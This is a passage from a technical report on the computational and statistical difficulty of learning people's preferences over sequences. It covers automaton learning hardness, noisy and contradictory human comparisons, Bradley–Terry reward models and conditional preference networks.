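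The rule that the learner would have to find is nevertheless simple. Kearns and Valiant include in each example the remainders of the encrypted number, its square, its fourth power and so on. In the toy version these are 31, 4 and 16. The secret exponent is 7 = 1 + 2 + 4, so decryption only requires multiplying the three together, which gives 1,984, and taking the remainder, which is 4. For other keys, the secret exponent determines which numbers in the list to multiply. A formula of moderate size can do this, so the hardness applies to learning such formulas. By an earlier result of Pitt and Warmuth, it also applies to learning automata of moderate size that accept only words of one fixed length.

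A fast learner for such automata would therefore break RSA even if it produced another kind of model, such as a neural network, as long as the model's predictions could be computed in polynomial time. Kearns and Valiant also show that the task remains as hard as breaking RSA even if the model may take any such form, may be much larger than the smallest consistent automaton, and has to agree with only slightly more than half of the sample.

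This conclusion needs a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. Chalermsook and colleagues cite work by Applebaum, Barak and Xiao which suggests that the usual kinds of reduction from NP-hard problems won't be enough to remove that assumption. The result also applies only to learners that receive random examples. Kearns and Valiant point out that Angluin's algorithm can learn automata if it can also query words of its choice.

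### From predicting comparisons to classifying words

Predicting comparisons could in principle be easier than classifying words. The following argument, also made here, shows that it isn't. Suppose a fast learner can predict comparisons after seeing random ones. It could then also learn to classify words as accepted or rejected:

1. Draw labelled words in pairs. If both words have the same label, record them as equally good. Otherwise, record the accepted word as better.
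2. Give these comparisons to the learner, which returns a program that predicts comparisons.
3. Choose a reference word whose label is known.
4. To classify a new word, ask the program to compare it with the reference word. If the prediction is "equally good", give the new word the same label. If it is "better", accept the word, and if it is "worse", reject it.

The comparisons in the first step come from a preference with two ranks, whose automaton has as many states as the one that accepts the words. Whenever the program predicts a comparison correctly, the new word gets the right label. If the program is wrong about 1 per cent of random pairs, then at least half of all reference words lead to wrong labels for at most 2 per cent of new words. A few tests on fresh examples are enough to find a good reference word.

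A fast learner that met the PAC standard for comparisons would therefore break RSA. In Kearns and Valiant's examples, about half of the originals are even, so the two words in a random pair are equally good about half the time, and a program that always answers "equally good" is right about half the time. If a fast learner could do noticeably better, comparing words with some fixed reference word would predict whether an original is even or odd noticeably better than guessing.

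The argument also rules out proper PAC learning of preference automata, unless NP = RP. If the learner returns a preference automaton, we can convert it to an ordinary automaton by making a state accepting if it has the same rank as an accepted reference word, and rejecting otherwise. This preserves the automaton's size and the bounds on its errors.

Reward models usually learn from choices in which one answer wins, so their training data may contain no ties. Suppose a reward model gives the worse word the higher reward in 1 per cent of pairs with one accepted and one rejected word. We can choose a cut-off so that the share of accepted words below it is about the same as the share of rejected words above it. Every accepted word below the cut-off forms a wrongly ordered pair with every rejected word above it, so the square of this share is at most about 1 per cent, and the share itself is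 at most about 10 per cent. Accepting only the words above the cut-off therefore classifies about nine in ten words correctly, which is much more accuracy than is needed to break RSA. So if RSA is secure, no fast method of fitting reward models can be this accurate for every preference that a small automaton represents.

### Automata that nobody designed to be hard

In all these proofs, an adversary chooses both the automaton and the examples. Trakhtenbrot and Barzdin's algorithm needs complete samples, and Angluin showed in 1978 that the problem becomes hard again if even a small fixed share of the verdicts is missing. Her result allows the gaps to be in the worst places. Kevin Lang tried random gaps instead and found in experiments that random automata could be learned approximately from a sparse random sample (*Random DFA's Can Be Approximately Learned from Sparse Uniform Examples*, 1992).

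Lang and Barak Pearlmutter later organised a competition, Abbadingo One, to see how far such methods could go. Contestants received labelled words from hidden random automata with roughly 64 to 512 states, and had to classify at least 99 per cent of the test words correctly. Rodney Price and Hugues Juillé shared first place. These automata have many more states than the dozen or so that exact search can usually handle, but the contestants did not have to prove that their automata were the smallest.

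Price's winning program also merged states, but it compared the possible merges and chose the one with the most evidence, whereas Rahmani and Fu's algorithm keeps the first merge that succeeds. The program measured evidence by counting the labels that agreed when the states below were merged too. The same count would work for comparisons, with ranks in place of labels. It could help with small samples, but it would not supply the missing links that caused most of the failures in the bee-robot experiment.

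*Efficient Learning of Typical Finite Automata from Random Walks*, by Freund, Kearns, Ron and colleagues (1997), gives a proof for an easier case, in which the automaton can have any transitions but its states are labelled at random. The learner watches the automaton read random letters and predicts each label before seeing it. The expected number of mistakes is polynomial. Random labels help because two different states then usually give different labels within a few more letters.

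*Learning DFA from Simple Examples* (Parekh and Honavar, 2001) restricts the examples instead. It draws them from a distribution that favours words a short computer program can print. If the automaton has a very short description, so do the words in some characteristic sample for it. A sample of polynomial size is then likely to contain these words, and RPNI can find the automaton. The result extends to all automata if the examples come from a teacher who knows the automaton and favours words that are simple to describe given that knowledge.

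| Work | Automaton | Examples | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lang | random | random words | good approximation in experiments |
| Freund and colleagues | any transitions, random labels | one random walk | few mistakes, proved for typical labels |
| Parekh and Honavar | short description, or a teacher who knows it | simple words are likelier | PAC learning, proved |
| Cheng | random transitions | random words of one length | accurate prediction, proved for most automata |

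None of these assumptions fits the garden well. Its automaton is far from random. Once the robot has pollinated two kinds of flower, no further letter can change the rank, whereas a random automaton usually keeps moving among many states. The ranks aren't random either, since three of the six states share the lowest one. Parekh and Honavar's assumption is more plausible for goals that someone can state in a sentence, but nobody can compute the distribution they assume exactly, and a robot's recorded routes may not follow it.

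Random examples can also make a learning problem easy by rarely including the hard cases. Suppose every word has twelve letters and each letter is equally likely to be t, d or o. A word that starts with t almost always meets goal p1, and any other word almost always meets p2. The exceptions are words with only one kind of flower, which have a probability of 3 × (1/3)¹², or 1 in 177,147. A three-state automaton that reads only the first letter would therefore be almost perfectly accurate on these words and meet any reasonable PAC standard, although it has no state for p3 or p4. Its errors matter in use if the robot ever stops after visiting only one kind of flower, which a small battery makes quite likely.

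There seems to be no study of how many states people's preferences over sequences require, or of how closely those preferences resemble any of the cases in the table. Researchers designed the garden and the tasks in OfficeWorld and CraftWorld around short rules that people can understand, so these examples may be simpler than people's actual preferences. The data needed to find out would also be difficult to collect, because it would require recovering people's automata, which is the same problem this report addresses.

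### A dispute about learning from human data

A similar question has divided researchers who study human cognition. Van Rooij, Guest, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, argue that learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable. They imagine an engineer who can use any learning method and draw as many examples as she likes of what people do in different situations. She has to find a program of limited length that does noticeably better than chance at behaving as a person might.

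Van Rooij and colleagues prove that a fast method for this task would solve a problem known to be hard. That problem is to tell whether some short program predicts the data perfectly or no short program predicts them noticeably better than chance, given that one of the two is true. They conclude that systems built from human data can't come close to human cognition in general, however impressive they look on particular tests.

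Michael Guerzhoy (2024) replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning Is Intractable*, objecting mainly that the proof depends on an unjustified assumption about the distribution of situations and behaviour. It assumes the learner must cope with essentially arbitrary distributions, but human behaviour produces data of a particular kind, which may be much easier to learn from. He sees two obstacles to repairing the proof: defining "human-like" precisely, and accounting for the tendency of real learning systems to favour some patterns over others.

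Guerzhoy's point about distributions also applies to preferences. Kearns and Valiant's theorem shows that no fast learner can handle every preference that a small automaton represents. Those preferences include some that no robot's owner has, such as preferring words that encode encrypted odd numbers to words that encode encrypted even ones. The preferences that people do hold could all be among the easy cases.

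His point about definitions matters less here, because the theorems in this section concern preferences that an automaton of a given size represents, and that class has an exact definition. It matters more when someone applies the theorems to people, because they then have to say which of these preferences people have.

The point about learning systems matters most when choosing a method. A learner that favours automata built from a few simple goals would fail on encrypted numbers, but it might do very well on preferences about gardens, and the hardness results don't rule this out.

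Van Rooij and colleagues are still right that good results on some tests don't establish a general ability to learn. If RSA is secure, any fast method that predicts people's comparisons well must rely on something special about their preferences or about the sample, and whether it will keep working for new people or new tasks depends on what it relies on. Rahmani and Fu's algorithm relies on a characteristic sample, and REMAP relies on a teacher who answers chosen questions without mistakes. It is much harder to say what a reward model fitted to people's choices relies on.

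## Allowing for answers that contradict each other

In a poll about public spending, participants compared ways of dividing a budget among three issues. One participant preferred a split of 25–50–25 to 42–32–26, 42–32–26 to 25–32–43, and 25–32–43 to 25–50–25. Amster, Akirav and colleagues (2025) give this as an example of a cycle in *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?*. No preference automaton of any size is consistent with all three answers, because its ranks are partially ordered and a partial order cannot contain a cycle.

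A single cycle among ten thousand answers makes the methods for fixed samples fail. State merging can't start, because its second step puts the ranks in order, and a cycle has no consistent order. A search with a SAT solver would rule out two states, then three, and so on without end. A learner that works with people therefore can't be required to reproduce every answer.

### How often people contradict themselves and each other

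Cycles within one person's answers seem to be fairly rare. In the budget poll, participants made all three comparisons within each of four groups of three budgets, and 69 of 76 participants had no cycle in any group. Someone answering at random would avoid cycles in all four groups about 32 per cent of the time. But at least 7 of the 304 groups contained a cycle, even after Amster and colleagues removed people who failed attention checks. At that rate, a sample with a hundred separate groups of three would have about a 90 per cent chance of containing a cycle.

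People change their answers far more often. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They repeated six of the questions twice in every session and analysed the answers of 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the question. The answers were least stable when each patient had several advantages over the other.

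In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of AI answers after three days. They preferred the same answer both times in 68.0 per cent of cases. The figure was 73.9 per cent when they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6 per cent when they had called it "slightly better".

These two results are closer than they look, because someone who departs from their usual answer 20 per cent of the time will answer a repeated question the same way 68 per cent of the time (1 − 2 × 0.2 × 0.8). *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) looked at how people scored similar prompts in two datasets and found that the typical annotator was routinely inconsistent, so the problem does not seem to come from a few careless people.

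Different people disagree at least as much. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts agreed 71.4 per cent of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8 per cent of the pairs. Jha's *Whose Gold?* (2026) found even less agreement. In its dataset of 10,461 comparisons of AI answers, the two experts who judged a pair disagreed 50.1 per cent of the time.

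### Repeating each question

The simplest remedy is to ask every question several times and keep the majority answer. Suppose each answer is correct with probability p, independently of the others, and the learner asks r times. Hoeffding's bound, a standard limit on how far an average of independent results can stray from its expected value, gives

probability of a wrong majority ≤ exp(−2r(p − ½)²)

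If 75 per cent of answers are correct, the right-hand side is exp(−r/8). Rahmani and Fu's algorithm needed about 10,000 comparisons to learn the garden from random words. For all 10,000 majorities to be right with 95 per cent probability, it is enough that

10,000 × exp(−r/8) ≤ 0.05

and so r ≥ 8 × ln 200,000 ≈ 97.6. The learner has to ask each question 98 times and collect 980,000 answers. At ten seconds each, that is about 2,700 hours, or more than a year of full-time work. The bound is somewhat pessimistic, but an exact calculation still gives 69 repetitions.

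The number of repetitions needed depends heavily on accuracy. By the same bound, 39 repetitions of each comparison are enough if 90 per cent of answers are correct, but the bound requires 611 if only 60 per cent are. Asking fewer questions also saves time. The active learner for the garden needed only about a hundred well-chosen comparisons. At 75 per cent accuracy, repeating each one 61 times would take about 17 hours in total, not counting the equivalence queries.

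Repetition fails if the errors aren't independent. An owner who misreads a symbol will misread it every time, and the 98 answers then contain no more information than the first. People may also remember their earlier answer and repeat it. Keswani and colleagues tried to prevent this by changing the order of the patients and of their features. Asking 98 different people avoids the memory problem but not a shared misunderstanding, and it assumes that they all have the same preference.

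It also fails when the two words are tied and the person has to pick one. Then p is ½, the exponent is zero, and no number of repetitions produces a reliable winner. Majorities among three tied words are arbitrary, so they form a cycle a quarter of the time. When two words are nearly tied, with p = 0.51, the bound requires about 61,000 repetitions of each of the 10,000 questions.

Words that the person can't compare cause similar trouble. In *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) assume that answers are unreliable both when two options are nearly identical and when they are too different to judge by the same standard. In their model, the noise in a person's judgement of an option grows with the squared distance between that option and the person's ideal. If this is right, an even split of answers doesn't show whether two words are equally good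 or incomparable. A preference automaton treats these two cases differently, so it is better to offer both as possible answers than to force a choice. The budget poll forced a choice, which may have produced some of its cycles.

### Discarding as few answers as possible

A learner can discard answers until the rest are consistent, instead of asking again. If every answer is a strict preference, we can draw each one as an arrow from the better word to the worse. Discarding as few answers as possible then means removing the fewest arrows needed to leave no cycles. This is the minimum feedback arc set problem, which is NP-hard.

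When answers contradict each other, it is hard to find an automaton that reproduces as many of them as possible, even with no limit on the automaton's size.

*Eliminating Inconsistencies among CP-Theory Qualitative Preferences* (Rauer, Basu and colleagues, 2026) studies the same task for preferences that people state as general rules. CP-theory is a logical language for such rules. For example, a rule might say that if public transport is affordable, an airport far from the city is better than one close by, whatever the land costs. Each rule produces arrows between many pairs of outcomes, and several rules can produce the same arrow. Removing an arrow therefore means discarding every rule that produces it, which may remove other arrows too.

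Rauer and colleagues consider two aims, discarding the fewest rules and losing the fewest arrows, and prove that both are NP-complete. In the hardness proof, every arrow of an ordinary graph has its own rule, so discarding a rule is the same as removing an arrow. They measure the problem by the size of the graph, which can be exponentially larger than the list of rules.

The exact method starts with only some of the cycles, since there may be exponentially many. An optimisation program chooses the set of rules with the lowest total penalty that breaks them. If other cycles remain, the method adds these to the list and solves the problem again. When none remain, the solution is optimal for the whole graph, because no set with a lower penalty breaks even the listed cycles.

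The tests used randomly generated rules, combining three sets at a time to imitate three people. With nine yes-or-no variables, there were about 470 rules and 4,000 arrows. The program took 66 to 86 seconds to find the smallest number of rules to discard to restore consistency, which was more than a third of the total. Discarding the fewest rules can mean removing more arrows than necessary. In one case with seven variables, discarding 98 rules restored consistency but removed 1,182 arrows, while discarding 154 rules removed only 644.

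Good approximations exist for tournaments, in which every pair of words has been compared and has a strict winner. The problem is still NP-hard there, but Ailon, Charikar and Newman found a simple method. It picks a word at random, puts the words that beat it on one side and those that lose to it on the other, and repeats this within each side. On average, the resulting order contradicts at most three times as many answers as the best possible order. Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy later showed that a polynomial-time algorithm can come within any fixed percentage of the fewest possible contradictions.

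Tournaments take a long time to collect, though. Comparing every pair of 200 words takes 19,900 comparisons, or about 55 hours at ten seconds each. Tournaments also exclude ties and incomparable words, and a ranking of 200 words gives no information about a 201st.

Discarding the fewest answers also does not always remove the wrong ones. In the cycle of three budgets, dropping any one answer restores consistency, and the data give no reason to drop one rather than another. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) applied this method to cyclic judgements by four language models. The method produced the best ranking for one model, but for the other three it did no better than counting how often each option won.

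### Scoring automata by likelihood

A third remedy keeps all the answers and assumes that some are wrong. In the simplest noise model, each answer is wrong with the same probability η, independently of the others, and the three possible wrong verdicts are equally likely. If an automaton disagrees with m of N answers, the probability of those answers is

(1 − η)^(N − m) × (η/3)^m

For a given η below one half, the automaton with the fewest mistakes has the highest likelihood. Unlike this model, the Bradley–Terry formula makes errors more likely when two options are close in value.

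Keeping the automaton small can also help correct wrong answers. The prefix tree can reproduce any consistent set of answers, including the wrong ones. A small automaton can't, because many comparisons end in the same pair of states and must all get the same verdict. Taking the majority answer for each pair can then correct errors without repeating any question.

A calculation for the garden shows how much this saves. Suppose the true automaton has six states, 75 per cent of answers are correct, and the learner picks the six-state automaton with the fewest mistakes. Take a rival that gets a tenth of all comparisons wrong. Where the two automata differ, the person's answer matches the true one with probability ¾ and the rival with probability at most ¼. The chance that the rival does at least as well over N random comparisons is then at most

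(1 − 0.1 × (1 − 2√(¾ × ¼)))^N ≈ 0.9866^N

There are 6¹⁸ transition tables and 209,527 ways to rank six states, which together give about 2 × 10¹⁹ automata. With 3,600 comparisons, the chances for all rivals at least this inaccurate add up to less than 2 per cent. Ten hours of single answers are therefore enough to get more than nine in ten comparisons right, whereas majority voting needed more than a year to get all 10,000 right. Dana Angluin and Philip Laird used a similar argument for noisy examples in 1988.

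In practice, nobody knows the right number of states in advance, so the learner also needs a penalty for size. One option is a prior that gives every size the same probability and divides it equally among the automata of that size. With η = ¼, each mistake then divides an automaton's likelihood by nine. There are about 40,000 times as many seven-state automata as six-state ones, so a seventh state is worth adding only if it removes at least five mistakes.

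The difficulty is finding the best automaton. The SAT translation from the section on fixed samples needs only a small change to do this. Each comparison gets an extra variable that switches off its conditions, and the solver minimizes the number of comparisons switched off. This search is likely to be slower than the search for a consistent automaton, because a wrong choice no longer leads to an immediate contradiction.

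Noise can make learning hard even when the examples are random. Suppose a word of n letters is good if the number of b's at certain secret positions is even. An automaton with about 2n states can check this by tracking the position and whether the count so far is even or odd. Without errors, each labelled word gives an equation about the secret positions, and slightly more than n random words are usually enough to find them. If a fixed share of the labels is wrong, the equations contradict each other, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding the positions. Cryptographers have built encryption schemes on the assumption that none exists.

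### A noisy teacher and noisy sensors

Active learning is especially sensitive to mistakes, because L* and the methods based on it decide whether two prefixes lead to the same state by checking whether their rows match exactly. One wrong entry makes two rows that should match look different. The learner then adds a state that doesn't exist and asks more questions to fill in its transitions, and some of the answers to those questions may also be wrong.

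Repeating each query resolves contradictory answers if the teacher's errors are independent. If the teacher always gives the same wrong answer about a word, repetition doesn't help, but the learned automaton may still be a good approximation. Khmelnitsky and colleagues tested this in 2022 by running L* with random tests on devices that misclassified some words. When the errors were random, the learned automaton tended to be closer to the original than the faulty device was. L* did poorly when the errors followed a pattern.

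Noise can also affect what the learner sees of a sequence, even if the verdict on it is correct. Parać, Nodari and colleagues (2024) study this case for reward machines in OfficeWorld in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels*. Their agent has an error-prone sensor for each event, such as reaching the coffee machine, but it always receives correct information about whether an attempt succeeded, failed or was still incomplete.

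PROB-IRM turns each uncertain run into several definite ones by sampling whether each event happened, according to its probability. It then looks for the machine that minimizes the length of its own description plus a penalty for every sampled run it gets wrong. This objective has the same form as a likelihood with a penalty for size. The agent learns to act with the current machine and replaces it when the machine no longer fits what happens.

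Parać and colleagues compared their agents with others that had correct, hand-written machines. The tasks were to bring coffee to an office, to bring coffee and mail, and to visit four places in order. They tested three noise levels, at which a sensor's report of an event was right 90, 80 or 50 per cent of the time. When only the sensors for a task's first events were noisy, the agents often did about as well as those with correct machines. The exceptions were the coffee-and-mail task at 50 per cent accuracy and the four-place task at 80 and 50 per cent.

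With noise in all the sensors, even the coffee task didn't finish within 24 hours at the 50 per cent level. Parać and colleagues put the practical limit at about 75 per cent. These figures don't apply directly to people's comparisons, where the sequence of events is usually clear and the verdict is in doubt.

### Error, disagreement and change

All three remedies treat contradictions as errors, but the answers may contradict each other because people really disagree. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) illustrates this with three raters and three options:

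| Rater | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | a | b | c |
| Second | b | c | a |
| Third | c | a | b |

Two of the three raters prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. Each rater is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. Any ranking of the three options contradicts at least four of the nine answers, so a noise model would treat at least four accurate answers as mistakes.

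Such cycles do not seem common among the top choices of real groups. *Soft Tournament Equilibrium* (2026) used 36 datasets of ballots, survey rankings and online votes. The reference solution was a single option in 33 of them. In the other three it was a set of three options, as a majority cycle at the top would produce.

Preference automata can combine people's preferences without voting. We can learn one automaton for each person, run them side by side, and count x as at least as good as y only if everyone does. This relation is always a preorder, so it can't contain a cycle. In the example, it makes all three options incomparable. But the numbers of states multiply, and with many people almost everything may become incomparable.

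It is harder to tell from people's choices whether they disagree or make mistakes. Jha looked at 2,885 pairs of AI answers on which two experts agreed with each other and so did two crowdworkers. On 9.2 per cent of these pairs, the experts and the crowdworkers chose opposite winners. A real difference between the groups could explain this, but so could random error. If everyone had the same preferences but picked the wrong answer 18 per cent of the time, the experts and the crowdworkers would still choose opposite winners on about 9 per cent of such pairs.

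Asking the same people the same question twice helps separate the two explanations. If everyone shares one preference and errs independently at the same rate, people agree with their own earlier answers as often as with someone else's. If they agree with themselves much more often than with each other, either their preferences differ or each person has their own persistent errors. This test requires a dataset that records who gave each answer. Jha found that two of the four datasets he considered couldn't be used to compare groups of annotators, one because it had only one person per conversation and the other because it didn't identify the annotators.

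*Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) provides a statistical test that can help with cycles. It splits the average preferences into a part that a single scale can explain and a cyclic part, and tests whether the cyclic part is larger than chance would produce. A positive result doesn't prove that the preferences form a cycle, because the part explained by the scale may still outweigh the cyclic part. A cycle may also appear because a person changed criteria between questions. In an example from *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020), an annotator ranks one sentence above a second and the second above a third for their grammar, but the third above the first for its fluency. A separate model for each criterion would remove this cycle.

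Preferences can also change over time. A change makes answers from the same period agree better than answers from different periods, whereas random errors should be equally common whether two answers are minutes or days apart. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session and found that, overall, the models agreed slightly less as the time between sessions grew, though some people changed much more than others. One type of model had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people whose answers and models were both relatively unstable than for the 147 who were stable in both respects.

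About half the participants relied on fewer patient features as the study went on. They may have been working out what mattered to them, in which case the later answers are the better guide. But they may have been getting tired, and then a learner should trust the earlier ones. The choices alone don't show which explanation is right, so Keswani and colleagues recommend asking people for their reasons as well.

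## Choosing a simpler family of preferences

Most of the difficulty so far has come from searching for an automaton. Developers of language models avoid the search by fitting a reward model, which may match the person's preferences only roughly. Another approach is to keep exact rules but allow only simple ones, such as rules about one attribute of an option at a time.

### Fitting a linear reward

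The simplest reward model describes each word by a fixed list of numbers, its features, such as how many tulips it contains. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, and the learner has to find the weights θ. Let x be the features of the preferred word minus those of the other word. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the loss for one comparison is

log(1 + exp(−θ·x))

This is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the person's answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that training a reward model therefore amounts to logistic regression, a standard statistical method, on differences in reward.

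Let p be the probability that the model gives to the observed answer in a comparison. The second derivative of the loss on that comparison, as the weights move in a direction v, is p(1 − p)(v·x)², which is never negative. The total loss is a sum of these losses, so it is convex. A search therefore can't get stuck at a local minimum above the lowest value, and standard methods can get as close to that value as desired in polynomial time.

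Contradictory answers cause no trouble here, but a complete lack of them can leave the model with no finite best fit. If some set of weights predicts every answer correctly, doubling the weights makes every answer more probable, and the doubling can be repeated forever. *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* (Li and Xu, 2026) discusses the usual remedies, which include limiting the weights or penalising large ones. These give a finite best fit, but the limit or penalty then largely determines how confident the model's predictions are.

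### How accurate the weights are

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, bound the error on the assumption that people's choices really do follow the Bradley–Terry formula with a linear reward. If n comparisons cover all d features, then with probability at least 1 − δ

error ≤ C × √((d + ln(1/δ)) / (γ²n))

The error here is the root mean square, over the sample, of the mistakes in the predicted reward difference between two compared options. Four times as many comparisons halve the bound. Zhu and colleagues don't specify the constant C, so the formula shows how the bound shrinks but not how many comparisons to collect.

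The number γ is the smallest value that p(1 − p) can take. If no two rewards differ by more than D, then

γ = 1 / (2 + exp(D) + exp(−D))

(The printed lemma has half this D in the exponents, but its proof supports the value given here.) The proof shows that moving away from the true weights raises the loss by at least γ times the squared error, apart from a slope caused by chance in the answers. That slope shrinks like √(d/n), so the minimum of the loss can't be far from the true weights.

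When D = 3, the better option wins at most 95 per cent of the time and γ is 0.045. When D = 6, γ falls to 0.0025 and the same bound requires about 335 times as many comparisons, because someone who almost always gives the same answer reveals which option is better but very little about how much better it is.

Li and Xu do not need to fix a limit on the weights in advance. For any fixed list of questions that can identify the weights, they give a number of answers above which a finite best fit very probably exists. They also show when the error of that fit is close to the smallest that any method could guarantee. Beyond the basic requirements, the number of answers this takes depends on how uncertainty is spread across the features, whereas some earlier results depended directly on the least certain direction.

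Small average errors on the compared pairs can still lead to bad decisions. Zhu and colleagues construct four options with true rewards of −0.9, −1, 0 and 0.1. The sample contains many comparisons of the first two options but only one of the second and third. The second option has a 27 per cent chance of winning that single comparison. If it wins, the fit gives a positive weight to a feature that only the first two options have, and a system that chooses the highest estimated reward picks one of those two instead of the fourth. The expected loss stays above 0.1 however large the sample is.

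Their remedy is to subtract an allowance for uncertainty from each estimate, larger for features that few comparisons cover. The loss then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The problem is a simple case of the over-optimisation that also affects large reward models. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) supports acting on the current estimate while the learner is still collecting comparisons. The usual alternative, adding a bonus for uncertain options, often takes a lot of computation.

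### When the choices don't fit the formula

The Bradley–Terry formula requires odds to multiply. If x beats y three times as often as it loses, and y does the same against z, then x must beat z nine times as often as it loses. When people's choices break this rule, fitting the model yields the Bradley–Terry probabilities closest to the true ones, with closeness weighted towards pairs that appear more often in the data (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026, *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*).

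Incomparable options show why this matters. Suppose a person prefers x to y 75 per cent of the time, can't compare z with either, and picks at random when forced to choose. With unlimited data and a separate reward for each option, the best fit gives these probabilities:

| Pair | True probability that the first wins | All pairs equally common | x and y compared eight times as often |
|---|---|---|---|
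| x and y | 75% | 67% | 73% |
| x and z | 50% | 58% | 62% |
| z and y | 50% | 58% | 62% |

The model ranks z below x and above y, although the person holds neither view. Its predictions depend on how often each pair appears, even when the person's preferences stay the same, and more data of the same kind would not help.

Developers can sometimes design their data collection so that the formula holds. Pukdee and colleagues show that it does if the preferred and rejected answers come independently from two sources, one for good answers and one for bad. The reward of an answer is then the logarithm of how many times more likely the good source is to produce it than the bad source. This reward reflects a person's preferences only as far as the two sources do.

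### An even number of a's

Suppose someone prefers words with an even number of a's to words with an odd number. A two-state automaton represents this exactly. Now take a reward model whose only feature is the number of a's, and test it on words with zero to four of them. There are six pairs of an even and an odd count:

| Even count | Odd count | Positive weight | Negative weight |
|---|---|---|---|
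| 0 | 1 | wrong | right |
| 0 | 3 | wrong | right |
| 2 | 1 | right | wrong |
| 2 | 3 | wrong | right |
| 4 | 1 | right | wrong |
| 4 | 3 | right | wrong |

The model gets three of the six pairs right whether the weight is positive or negative. If the sample contains each pair once, the best weight is zero, because the six differences in count add up to zero and so the slope of the loss is zero there. A computer finds this fit quickly, and the fitted model gives each outcome of every comparison a probability of one half.

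Adding powers of the count of a's as features helps only for short words. The reward has to alternate between rising and falling with each extra a, so words with up to N a's require a polynomial of degree at least N. A single feature that records whether the count is even works for words of any length, but someone has to think of including it.

A linear reward can also reproduce the ranks of any preference automaton if they are totally ordered and we already know its transitions. We use one feature for each state, equal to 1 if the word ends there and 0 otherwise. Learning is easy with fixed features because the hard part, finding the transitions, has already been done.

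A linear reward can also express some preferences that no preference automaton can. For example, a negative weight on length represents "shorter is better" for words of any length. But Rahmani and Fu's objection about incomparable options applies to a linear reward whatever features it uses.

### Neural reward models

A neural network can learn its own features. Zhu and colleagues analyse a version in which the features come from a language model with its last layer removed, and training adjusts only the weights applied to those features. In practice, developers usually train the rest of the network too. The loss is then no longer convex in the trained weights, so training may stop at a poor solution.

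For nonlinear rewards, Zhu and colleagues prove an error bound with an extra term that depends on how sharply the reward curves as the network's parameters change. This term doesn't shrink as the sample grows, and they leave open how to remove it. They also show that, with unlimited data, the true parameters minimize the loss, but training may not find them. If RSA is secure, Kearns and Valiant's worst-case limit applies here too.

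Neural reward models have nevertheless worked well enough to help produce InstructGPT and ChatGPT. One likely reason is that training starts from a network that has already learned many useful distinctions from text. The preferences that matter in practice may depend much more on those distinctions than on properties like whether a letter appears an odd or even number of times.

When people compare whole runs, a common model gives each step a reward and adds up the rewards. If the reward for pollinating a flower doesn't depend on what came before, td and dt have the same total, so the model can't express the garden owner's preference for td. To express preferences that depend on history, the reward for each step must also depend on a record of earlier events.

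A recurrent network can keep such a record because it reads one letter at a time and passes a list of numbers to the next step. It can imitate any automaton by storing a 1 for the current state and a 0 for every other state. A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, processes all the letters together in a fixed number of layers, but it can combine neighbouring letters in pairs. For the parity of a's, each a means "switch" and every other letter means "stay", and two switches combine into a "stay". Twelve letters take four rounds of pairing, and the number of rounds grows with word length, so a fixed number of layers is enough only up to some length.

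A network that can represent a preference may still fail to learn it. If it is trained on words with up to four a's, it may fit every comparison and still make mistakes on words with five, because many rules agree on the shorter words.

### Rules about one attribute at a time

The other way to simplify the problem is to keep exact answers and restrict the form of the preference. A conditional preference network, or CP-net, describes options by a fixed list of attributes. Each rule gives the preferred value of one attribute when everything else is equal. That value may depend on other attributes, called the attribute's parents.

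*Learning Conditional Preference Networks* (Koriche and Zanuttini, 2010) uses the example of Susan, whose domestic robot chooses her evening clothes. She prefers a black jacket to a white one and black pants to white ones. She wants a red shirt if the jacket and pants have the same colour, and a white shirt otherwise. Her coat, hat and shoes don't matter. A CP-net represents these preferences with six rules, one each for the jacket and pants and four for the shirt.

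One outfit is better than another if a series of single changes, each an improvement under some rule, leads from the worse to the better. No such series connects a white shirt worn with a black jacket and white pants to the same shirt worn with a white jacket and black pants. The two outfits are incomparable because the rules don't determine whether the jacket or the pants matter more.

A CP-net is acyclic if no attribute depends on itself through a chain of parents. Acyclic CP-nets never produce a cycle of preferences, and a computer can quickly find the best option when some attributes are fixed. Comparing two arbitrary options is NP-hard in general, but if they differ in only one attribute, a single rule determines which is preferred.

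### What questions add to counterexamples

Koriche and Zanuttini prove that no algorithm can learn complete acyclic CP-nets, which have a rule for every case, from a polynomial number of equivalence queries alone. A faster computer would not help, because the queries provide too little information.

Suppose there are 1,024 yes-or-no attributes, and the preferred value of one of them is "yes" if ten particular others are all "yes", and "no" otherwise. There are about 3 × 10²³ ways to choose the ten. If the learner proposes a CP-net with at most a million rules and links, an unhelpful teacher can always find a counterexample that rules out at most 184,756 of these choices. The learner could therefore need more than 10¹⁸ counterexamples.

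The learner can avoid this by also asking which of two options is better. Suppose Susan preferred a red shirt with one outfit and a white shirt with another. To find out why, the robot changes half of the other clothes in the first outfit to match the second and asks about the shirt again. If her preference changes, that half contains a parent of the shirt attribute. Otherwise, the other half contains one. Each round halves the number of candidates, so finding one parent among n attributes takes at most log₂ n questions, rounded up.

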